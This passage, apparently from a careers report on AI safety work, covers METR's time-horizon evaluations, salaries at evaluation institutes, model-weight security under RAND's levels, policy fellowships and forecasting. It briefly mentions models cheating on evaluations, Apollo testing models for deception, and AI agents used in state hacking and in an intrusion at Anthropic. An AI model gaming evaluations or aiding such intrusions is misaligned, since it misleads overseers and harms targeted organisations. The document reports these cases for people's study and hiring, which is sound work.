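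A new suite therefore goes out of date very quickly. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a 27-hour horizon would reach roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Human comparisons would become very expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than $1 million. With 270-hour tasks, it would take 27,000 hours, more than 13 years of full-time work for one person. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and was already estimating the others.

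Longer tasks are also harder to score automatically, because more of the work depends on judgement. METR has started to include such tasks. In one, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

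The evaluation result is encouraging for anyone who wants this job, and it fits the low success rate of OpenAI's agents at building test environments. But METR's staff were judging attempts at their own work and may have been strict. Models are also improving at tasks that are difficult to score, so people's advantage over them could be short-lived.

Critics doubt that the time horizon measures anything important. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample and that the tasks are artificial. In METR's tasks, for example, mistakes rarely have consequences, and the model never has to coordinate with anyone else. METR acknowledges these differences from real work, and has found that models do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the work as a whole.

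In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with data from inside two companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap comes from who is timed on the tasks, since an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than METR's outsiders, but that would still leave a three- or fourfold difference. Naam's benchmark figures are also projections from a separate index of AI ability, not direct measurements by METR.

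Even so, adding more self-contained programming puzzles would extend the chart but wouldn't address Witkin's or Naam's criticism. Tasks with unclear goals, unfamiliar code and other people's mistakes would be more informative, but they are much harder to score fairly. An engineer who can design such tasks is more useful to METR than one who can only make the existing suite run faster.

### Who is hiring

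METR had about 30 staff in spring 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It has since advertised for someone to run evaluations. In that posting, METR said that its time-horizon suite was close to saturation, that it expected to run a second version on models within 6 to 18 months, and that it wanted to do more evaluations and do them faster. It has also begun to measure what models tend to do and how easily people can monitor them.

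METR now uses a single application for its research jobs. Its *Member of Technical Staff* posting offers $286,000 to $503,000 for on-site work in Berkeley. A copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* from March 2026 gives a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional people. The pay reflects the senior skills described in that copy, which are judging other researchers' work, catching problems early, and telling when a project needs more rigour and when it is good enough to release.

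METR (2026) also advertised a more conventional engineering job, for an infrastructure engineer to manage its cloud services and its deployment of Inspect. It said it could probably sponsor an H-1B work visa that is exempt from the annual cap. Most companies have to enter a lottery for H-1B visas, so foreign applicants have a better chance at METR than at many American employers.

The UK AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 postings from public bodies in the three years of 80,000 Hours job board data. Research was a main skill in 54.4% of the institute's postings, policy in 39.1% and software engineering in 33%. Among the other public bodies, only 20 of 171 postings (11.7%) required software engineering. The board therefore shows few options outside the institute for engineers who want to work on AI safety in government.

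The institute's engineers also need research skills more often than engineers at AI companies do. Research was a main skill in 45 (63%) of its 71 software engineering postings, compared with 44% at the large AI developers. That leaves 26 postings for engineers without a research background.

In 2025 the institute offered most technical recruits between about £65,000 and £145,000, all of it well below METR's minimum. Applicants did a technical take-home exercise and then discussed it in an interview. Staff needed security clearance. Civil service nationality rules normally applied, but the institute encouraged people who did not meet them to apply.

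Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, paid more than some of these institutes and less than others. Its 2025 advertisements for evaluation engineers offered roughly £100,000 to £180,000 and visa sponsorship. Like other institutes, it gave applicants a work test, a sample of the job's real tasks. Its technical interviews resembled the daily work and left out the abstract coding puzzles that large technology companies favour.

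Newcomers can practise with Inspect, a free tool that both METR and the UK institute use. A small evaluation with a few well-designed tasks, the times people took to complete them and an honest account of how models cheated would demonstrate most of the skills in these postings. It would also be harder to hand over to a coding agent than reimplementing another algorithm.

### Compared with a job at an AI company

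METR's salaries are competitive with those of many technology companies, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. That has become a bigger disadvantage since Anthropic's shares began trading in November. The UK institute offers neither shares nor comparable salaries. It probably finds it hardest to keep experienced engineers, since AI companies often want to hire the people who can evaluate a frontier model well. That turnover may help people early in their careers, because it opens up positions and gives junior staff responsibility sooner.

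The main attraction of working at these institutes is independence, since an evaluator's salary and shares do not depend on whether a model is released on time. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropy and takes none from the big AI companies, although they give it computing credits in exchange for help with testing their models. The companies' power to refuse access matters more than the credits, because it gives an institute some reason to stay on good terms with them even if they pay it nothing.

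Testers' access to AI companies has improved a lot. For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR had OpenAI answer a checklist meant to reveal whether the test results could be misleading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in 2026 METR staff examined Anthropic's data on training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed employees. METR based the 1.9-fold estimate of Anthropic's speed-up on this review, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It gave very little weight to informal staff polls in which some people said they were working up to 12 times faster.

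Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. An engineer inside Anthropic can see the same kind of evidence every day, but has even less freedom to publish it.

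More evaluators may soon work inside the companies. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. This would reduce the companies' advantage in access, and would also make the institutes responsible for more of the companies' secrets. METR is already hiring engineers to protect such secrets. Its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* posting offers $328,000 to $579,000, more than its research jobs, and stresses that METR's work depends on the trust of AI companies, governments and the public.

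## Information security engineers

METR needs a few engineers to guard other companies' secrets, but the frontier AI companies need many more to guard their own, above all the weights of their models. A company can filter what users send, close suspicious accounts, and train a model to refuse to help with weapons. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model unmonitored on their own machines and train the refusals away. Google DeepMind (2025) gave as a reason for protecting weights that access to them allows someone to remove most safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves also escape the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

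Stealing a model may also be far cheaper than training one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Once a thief had the weights, running such a model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

Protecting a model's weights from theft helps reduce existential risk if the model can do something very dangerous, such as help design a pandemic virus. The work matters less if anyone can download an equally capable model, which is why RAND left models with public weights out of its study. Weight security also protects a company's lead over its rivals, so people who object to working for AI companies may object to this job too.

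### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It used this analysis to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

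| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | A skilled criminal looking for an easy victim | Storage of weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
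| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | An intelligence agency that runs over 100 such operations a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A national cyber agency with the weights among its few main targets | Complete isolation of stored weights from other networks, eight layers |

The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the large size of the weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and the only connection out of its storage carries one megabyte a second, copying the whole model would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and would disrupt legitimate use.

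They largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the highest. Some believed SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a state had made a top priority. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Companies have since adopted parts of the scheme. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its standard for models with dangerous misuse capabilities to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept weaker security if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.

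Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company argued that it could fall behind if it alone met some of its earlier commitments, but it did not lower its existing protections. Both companies have therefore tied their security partly to what their competitors do, which limits how far an engineer at either one can raise the standard alone.

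Others are helping to develop a standard for the highest level, SL5. They include more than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, national security and other fields, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The standard's first version focuses on buildings, hardware and other things that companies must plan years ahead, so that they can still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

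RAND has also extended its security levels to the ideas behind the models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways a company could lose its training methods. These methods are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are also harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can reveal one in a short conversation, which limits on network speed cannot prevent. The main defence is to divide the information so that few people know all of it, which makes collaboration harder.

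### What the work consists of

In the three years of job board data, information security was a main skill in 314 (48.7%) of the 645 postings from large AI developers, ahead of software engineering and research. It appeared with software engineering in 129 postings (20%) and with research in 52 (8%), so at least 133 security postings had neither as a main skill. Not all of these jobs involve protecting model weights, because the data include jobs elsewhere in Google, such as a product manager for AI security. Other employers placed 369 of the board's 683 information security postings.

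Engineers who protect model weights and infrastructure build systems that control what each person and program can access. Anthropic's security engineering team designs the authentication system for training infrastructure and the cryptography that protects weights and training data (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has also advertised for an engineer to secure its machines' operating systems without slowing down training.

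Insider threats are harder to stop because an employee may already have permission to use the model. An engineer can give researchers an interface that runs their experiments without letting them copy the weights, require a second person to approve sensitive actions, and set up alerts for unusual activity. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, but others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

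In October 2026, news emerged of an FBI case against an engineer accused of recording internal OpenAI meetings with a hidden device (Big Bang News, *Hackeo a Anthropic*, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in in July suggested that AI agents can pose a similar threat when a company gives them broad access to its systems.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 experts ranked the field's needs. Research on how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Two hardware projects were among the ten most important: confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read, and a tamper-resistant module for storing model weights.

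Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and the paper ranks standards for such testing second on its list of cost-effective projects. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. There is less reason to suspect bias in the hardware recommendations, and RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step.

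Vulnerability researchers try to find flaws before attackers do. In the past, they mostly examined their employer's own software. Anthropic has advertised for an *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards* to apply the same skill to reducing the risk that criminals will use the company's models to automate attacks on other people.

### One posting and one fellowship

Anthropic's July 2026 posting for a *Security Labs Engineer* offers $405,000 to $485,000 in San Francisco. The engineer runs experiments of about six months each on questions the company cannot yet answer. In one project, the engineer would build a mock research environment under extreme isolation, have researchers work in it, and measure how much productivity they lose. Another project examines whether staff can do research without access to the raw weights. The posting also lists confidential computing, which RAND's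 experts endorsed two years earlier but whose feasibility Anthropic describes as an open question.

Anthropic requires applicants to have at least seven years' experience in software or security engineering, so a programmer who has never had a security job can qualify. They must know Python and a systems language such as Rust, Go or C++, and be able to set up and take down isolated cloud environments quickly. Some of their experience should be in prototyping or applied research, and they should be able to turn six weeks of experiments into a two-page memo. Experience with applied cryptography, classified networks and breaking into systems is useful but optional.

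Anthropic required much less experience for its AI Security Fellowship, which pays $3,850 a week in the US for four months. This is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, roughly half the minimum salary for the Labs job. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, applicants needed fluent Python, a strong technical background, permission to work in the US, UK or Canada, and an interest in moving into AI safety, but they did not need previous research experience. They could strengthen their applications with open-source contributions, bug bounty rewards, or security flaws they had found and reported.

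The fellowship covers only part of information security. Fellows study how AI can help defenders secure code and infrastructure, and they mostly use public models and outside computing services. They can learn a lot about finding flaws this way, but much less about running a company's access controls or protecting its model weights.

### What carries over from ordinary security work

Most of the skills in RAND's first two levels are standard in the industry. A security engineer at a bank already manages passwords and permissions, installs updates, checks suppliers and responds to incidents. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that these basics matter, because a team must be able to monitor its own network before it can add much more protection. They also warned that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, since a thief could steal the weights from a forgotten copy on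 a badly protected server.

From SL3 upwards, a team needs people with rarer experience, who have dealt with the persistent, well-funded groups that often work for governments. At SL4 it also needs staff who can find previously unknown flaws themselves, and the authority to refuse other departments' requests to weaken security. Former employees of intelligence agencies, defence contractors and the largest cloud providers are the obvious candidates.

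A newcomer from any of these places still has to learn how AI research works. A bank can lock down a payment system that rarely changes, but researchers rewrite their experiments every day and need the model weights for many of them. If security slows them down too much, they may look for ways around it. The Labs engineer therefore works alongside the research teams and records where strict controls disrupt their work.

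*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for AI security, despite the number of vacancies. Existing programmes concentrate on research, although regulators and other policy bodies need security expertise too. The nature of the work probably explains some of the shortage. A fellow in interpretability can publish a paper based on a public model, whereas someone who secures a company's training cluster needs access that few outsiders get and usually can't publish the details. Many employers also want years of experience with production systems, which people can get in an ordinary security job but not in a course of a few months. For most people, such a job is probably the more reliable way into the field.

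### Whether AI will reduce the demand

AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in software. Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, compared with 22 found by an earlier Anthropic model. These figures come from a job site's summary of an April 2026 Ars Technica report, which appears alongside Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* posting. People whose main skill is searching code for familiar types of bug now face competition from models that can do this very quickly.

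Attackers also use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against around 30 organisations, with limited human involvement. According to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025), a small number of the attacks succeeded. At the peak of the activity, Claude made several requests a second, faster than any human team could.

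An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 showed more clearly how such an attack looks to defenders. Cathedral, a security startup, was taking part in the company's bug bounty scheme. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported that Cathedral's researchers failed to get in after several days of trying, and that its AI agents then took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' business software. The researchers had been attacking Anthropic's own software, which was probably the harder target, so the two attempts are not a fair comparison of people and machines.

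Cathedral said its agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the intruders had not reached source code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the scheme's rules. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so it had a commercial reason to make the result sound serious. But Inc. Russia reported that Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, also considered it serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

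Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It had to keep the affected services disconnected until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Anthropic's engineers could not fix the flaws themselves, even if an AI model could have written the code quickly.

People are often slow to install fixes for software flaws. RAND describes a ransomware group that between 2015 and 2018 used flaws identified as early as 2010. Intruders at the password manager LastPass first exploited a flaw in software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix came out. These cases predate today's AI models, which can write fixes as well as find flaws. Someone still has to check that each fix works and install it on every affected machine, so a sudden rise in discoveries can create more work than it saves.

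AI also creates more software to defend. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked research on making AI-written code more secure fifth in importance. For the next few years, AI will probably increase the total demand for security engineers while reducing the value of routine bug-hunting. Engineers who design isolated systems, manage suppliers and decide which flaws to fix first should benefit most. Newcomers may lose some of the simple tasks people used to learn from. In her review, Zurek was unsure how models like Mythos would change security careers and asked for a good forecast.

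## Technical staff in AI policy

Governments also want people who understand how to protect model weights, mainly to check companies' defences. In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications to the office that enforces the EU's AI Act, listing weight security and confidential computing among the skills needed. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) also invites applications from people who can test models, write software or follow the supply chain for AI chips. All these recruits would work alongside lawyers and policy officers.

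On the 80,000 Hours job board, 24.4% of postings had policy as a main skill and 11.3% combined it with research, but far fewer combined it with software engineering. At most about 12% of the policy postings had both tags, because the pair is missing from the list of most common combinations in Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), where the last entry has 104 postings. Public bodies other than the UK AI Security Institute rarely ask for software engineering, but 128 of their 171 postings (75%) had policy as a main skill. Most technical people in policy probably write little code and use their knowledge to judge, explain and draft.

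### Research on whether a rule could work

Think tanks employ technical governance researchers to assess whether proposed rules are technically feasible. For example, the US restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to get around the limits. One possible remedy is a chip whose location can be checked remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

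The scheme fails if the owner can copy the key and put it in another device close to the server. A researcher has to estimate how much that would cost a smuggler, and whether chips already on the market could get the feature through a software update. Making a chip report what its owner does with it is harder still. A count of its calculations would not distinguish training a new model from running an old one for customers. Traffic between chips is a better clue, since training usually ties thousands of them together, but an owner who knows the rule can try to disguise the pattern.

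Yannick Muehlhaeuser, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, works on such hardware mechanisms and on ways to verify what AI developers do, according to his staff page. He has two degrees in physics, and his graduate work was on the interpretability of neural networks.

### Standards, laws and enforcement

Drafting testing standards requires similar judgement. If companies test an AI agent that books flights by checking only that it booked the right one, they will miss any serious mistake it made on the way. Sayash Kapoor, one of the sceptics who expect AI to remain a controllable tool, gives this example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Whoever drafts the standard has to decide which steps testers must record and how to score an agent that reaches the right result in a dangerous way.

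The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works with companies and other outside groups on early texts called "zero drafts". These drafts then go to the private organisations that set standards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. In summer 2026 NIST advertised for an AI standards coordinator to defend its technical positions in those organisations' meetings. A bachelor's degree in computer science was one way to qualify. NIST assessed applicants on one technical criterion, AI, and two non-technical ones: influencing and negotiating, and planning and evaluating.

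Advisers to legislators usually cover more subjects. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in the US Congress, lists the duties of five former fellows in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of them, Dhruv Kathuria, covers emerging technologies for a congresswoman, along with labour, trade, manufacturing and telecommunications.

Setting deadlines for reporting AI incidents is one part of legislation that requires computing knowledge. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, while California's law gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Staff who advise on such a deadline need to know how companies log what their models do, how soon anyone reviews the logs, and how much a company can reliably say after three days.

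Regulators then apply the laws. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. In Brussels, the AI Office can demand documents, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. Its technology specialists design and run tests of AI models, watch for new risks, and investigate possible breaches in teams with lawyers. If a company reports that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, a specialist might examine whether the company's testers gave up too early. An evaluation engineer at METR would check the same thing, but the specialist's findings may have to withstand a legal challenge.

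AI companies need staff to deal with these rules. Policy was a main skill in 90 of the 645 postings from large AI developers (14%), and Zurek cites Google's advertisement for a senior policy specialist on AI transparency as an example. To meet a 72-hour deadline, a company needs alerts that detect incidents, records of what the model did, and a definition of which events count. Policy staff also write companies' internal safety rules, such as which test results should trigger tighter security, and to do this well they need to know what the tests miss. Others lobby governments. November's MisAnthropic Statement criticizes Anthropic's lobbying, among other things, so critics of the AI companies may object to these jobs even more than to research jobs.

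### What technically strong candidates lack

People who hire for governance told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulators can do, and how policy is made. For example, an engineer might recommend that an agency require location reports from every exported chip. A colleague with government experience would first ask whether the agency has the legal power to do so, which other departments have to agree, and whether anyone in Congress would defend the rule against the chip makers.

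A programmer can look up an agency's legal powers, but the interviewees thought that reading alone could not teach political timing, how to build relationships across party lines, or how to get something through a bureaucracy. People learn these by working in government, as interns or with a mentor. The interviewees also said that social skills separate successful candidates from others whose analysis is just as strong. Policy staff have to work with opponents, accept getting only part of what they wanted, and persist through frustrating processes. They spend much of their time explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports.

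The leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 considered one to three years of general policy experience plenty for someone entering AI policy. They counted reading, building relationships, understanding legislation, contributing to public consultations and legal work as experience. A programmer could start on several of these without leaving a software job. MATS's interviewees considered a placement in a congressional office, agency or think tank far more valuable than an independent policy project. A good response to a consultation would still give an employer a sample of clear technical writing.

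80,000 Hours also found that employers had trouble hiring Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field. Europeans with a technical background therefore have an unusual advantage, since many public jobs in Brussels are open only to European citizens.

The evidence for all of this is thin, because MATS interviewed few people in governance and 80,000 Hours published no breakdown of its answers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* bases its list of policy skills on five posts. The most comprehensive public account it found of what employers want dates from 2023, before the AI Office existed. Newer, unpublished data point to shortages of both people who combine technical and policy knowledge and experienced political operators. If the shortage of political operators is larger, recruiting more programmers will do little to fix it.

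### How software engineers have moved into policy

Lauren Luo studied computer science and American studies at Wellesley College and became a software engineer at Instagram, where she built privacy systems for responding to consent orders, which are settlements that bind a company to a regulator's conditions. TechCongress then placed her with Senator Amy Klobuchar, for whom she worked on AI, data privacy, antitrust and consumer protection, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Her engineering job had already given her some experience of regulation, which programmers at many large companies can get by volunteering for compliance projects.

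Others have followed the same route. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* includes Matthew McMillan, a software developer with two computer science degrees, who went to work for Representative Lori Trahan. But by December 2025, only 35 of the 130 fellows TechCongress had placed (27%) had become permanent congressional staff. Five of them came from the 2025 group, and Luo was not among the five. The 27% figure excludes fellows who went on to agencies or think tanks, so it probably understates how many stayed in policy.

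Erich Grunewald earned a degree in computer engineering at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and worked as a software engineer before joining a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where he studies policy on computing power, according to Lawfare's *Erich Grunewald*. *Erich Grunewald*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists his work on chip smuggling and export controls. Neither profile mentions a fellowship. IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance* introduces a guide he wrote for 80,000 Hours on careers for experts in AI hardware. Short biographies like his show that such a move is possible, but they don't include how many applications it took.

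IAPS runs a three-month fellowship open to people with technical backgrounds. Fellows write policy memos, brief officials and meet weekly with a mentor. The summer 2026 fellowship paid $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows, according to Opportunities for Everyone's *The 2026 Fully Funded IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*.

The Horizon Fellowship pays considerably more for a placement in government. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for 2027. Fellows with a PhD or at least three years of relevant experience receive a base salary of $130,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. The base salary is at least $190,000 for senior fellows and $78,000 for junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks and stay for six months. Applicants need to know their technology well but do not need policy experience. They answer written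 questions, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test.

Horizon also tries to fill the gap that MATS's interviewees described. From January to March, fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. This training is part-time and remote, so they can keep their jobs. They spend April and May applying to agencies, congressional offices or think tanks, while Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Most start work in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host organisation directs their work. People who cannot commit to a full-time placement can apply to Horizon's Career Accelerator, which supports mid-career professionals through a transition of three to 12 months, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

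According to Horizon, more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. TechCongress's figure is about a third of that, but it counted only jobs in Congress, so the two aren't directly comparable. Neither figure accounts for alumni who would have found policy jobs anyway.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticizes Horizon's ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members broadly believe that AI could be catastrophic if people do not manage it carefully. The newspaper reports that fellows have sometimes worked on policies that affect the movement's goals. Host offices supervise the fellows and can turn candidates down, which limits Horizon's influence. But Horizon chooses which candidates it trains and introduces, and most offices have no other way to get an AI expert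 for free. Fellows are likely to be asked who pays their salaries.

In Europe, the Talos Fellowship starts with eight weeks of online study, followed by a week in Brussels and, for some fellows, a paid placement of four to six months. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey recommended it more often than any other programme except BlueDot's courses. Mason-Williams's *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* describes workshops on how the EU makes policy and how to pitch new policies, along with talks by staff from the AI Office and other organisations. Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into jobs that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety, though it published the figure in an appeal for €200,000 and so had an incentive to count generously.

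*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and guesses that several hundred fellows finish them each year. At least a few of the programmes left places unfilled, even though most had plenty of applicants. This may be because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

### Citizenship, clearance, location and pay

Policy jobs exclude more people by nationality than most technical jobs. The AI Office hires only EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. Some government jobs also require a degree in law or policy. For its technical jobs in 2024, the AI Office required a master's degree in a technical or other relevant subject and at least a year's experience, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. In 2026 it invited strong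 general software engineers to apply if they could show an interest in AI.

The Commission expects to fill about 40 contract jobs at the AI Office during 2027, if the budget allows. The jobs are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The Commission keeps applications in a database and searches them when a vacancy arises, so applicants may wait months before being considered. They may then have to take a multiple-choice test before an interview. The first contract lasts a year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

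The Commission did not give a salary, but a posting on EU Bubble Jobs for a finance job at the same grade in Brussels lists basic pay of about €4,450 to €6,450 a month, or roughly €53,000 to €77,000 a year. The table compares this with a US government job that NIST (2025) advertised and with the think-tank fellowship in GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

| Position | Pay | Location | Who can apply |
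|---|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist, EU AI Office | About €4,450 to €6,450 a month | Brussels | EU citizens |
| AI research scientist, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $120,579 to $195,200 a year | Washington or San Francisco | US citizens |
| Winter fellow, GovAI | $21,000 for three months | Washington | Anyone with the right to work in the US |

GovAI does not sponsor visas for this fellowship. It has no strict degree requirements and welcomes computer scientists and promising undergraduates. Applicants first submit a written application, and some then take a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning. Those who get through do a paid work test at home, followed by an interview and reference checks.

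Location is another limit, because people in policy usually have to be near the officials they hope to influence, in Washington for US policy or Brussels for EU policy. IAPS lets its fellows work remotely, but in 2026 it required all of them to spend the first 12 days in Washington.

Security clearance can delay a job even after an offer. In September 2026, the US cyber defence agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). People who already have clearance can start much sooner, so Horizon preferred them for its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced professionals in the executive branch. According to Opportunity Desk, Horizon required US citizenship but expected that some placements would not need clearance.

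Some applicants also have to disclose their finances. NIST's 2026 posting for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, who would test AI models and brief officials, requires a confidential financial disclosure and drug tests. The AI Office has its own rules on conflicts of interest. Anyone who leaves an AI company but keeps shares in it should ask about these rules before applying.

The US centre is a poor prospect for now. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* showed that none of the centre's six teams was hiring. Fresh Gov Jobs reported that earlier in the year the partnerships team had advertised for a computer scientist to write technical guidelines on AI testing and security. The Associated Press reported that by November the centre had lost staff, had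 no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. METR's lowest advertised salary for research staff, $286,000, is well above the highest at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kratsios wanted experts to do "tours of duty" at the centre, and said this would take more money. A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

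Americans who want to work on standards in the meantime can look elsewhere in NIST. When it sought a standards coordinator in the summer, NIST said the occupation had a severe shortage of candidates. That job required at least a year of fairly senior experience, but NIST also has junior researchers working on AI standards through a programme with universities. Sigma Xi's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)* lists one such job at $60,000 to $120,000.

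## Strategy researchers and grantmakers

In AI safety, "strategy" means deciding which risks, research and policies deserve effort, given how AI is likely to develop. For example, a nonprofit might choose between funding a five-year doctoral programme in interpretability and funding a team to draft a law this year. The students will graduate too late to help if AI takes over most AI research in 2027, but they may be the better investment if that takes until 2040.

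Strategy researchers estimate which of these futures is more likely. They publish forecasts, scenarios and data, for instance on how much computing power companies use to train models. People in strategy posts inside an organisation decide what it should do, such as which projects to start or drop. The 80,000 Hours job board tags both kinds of job "strategy". By March 2026 it had given 300 postings that tag, and 104 of these were also tagged "management". Research was a main skill in at most 104 of the 300, so most of them were not research jobs.

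### A forecast and the code behind it

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes regular forecasts of AI progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates when an "Automated Coder" will exist, defined as AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

Their simplest model starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. It assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at which the Automated Coder exists, and d is the doubling time, the wait is:

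t = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

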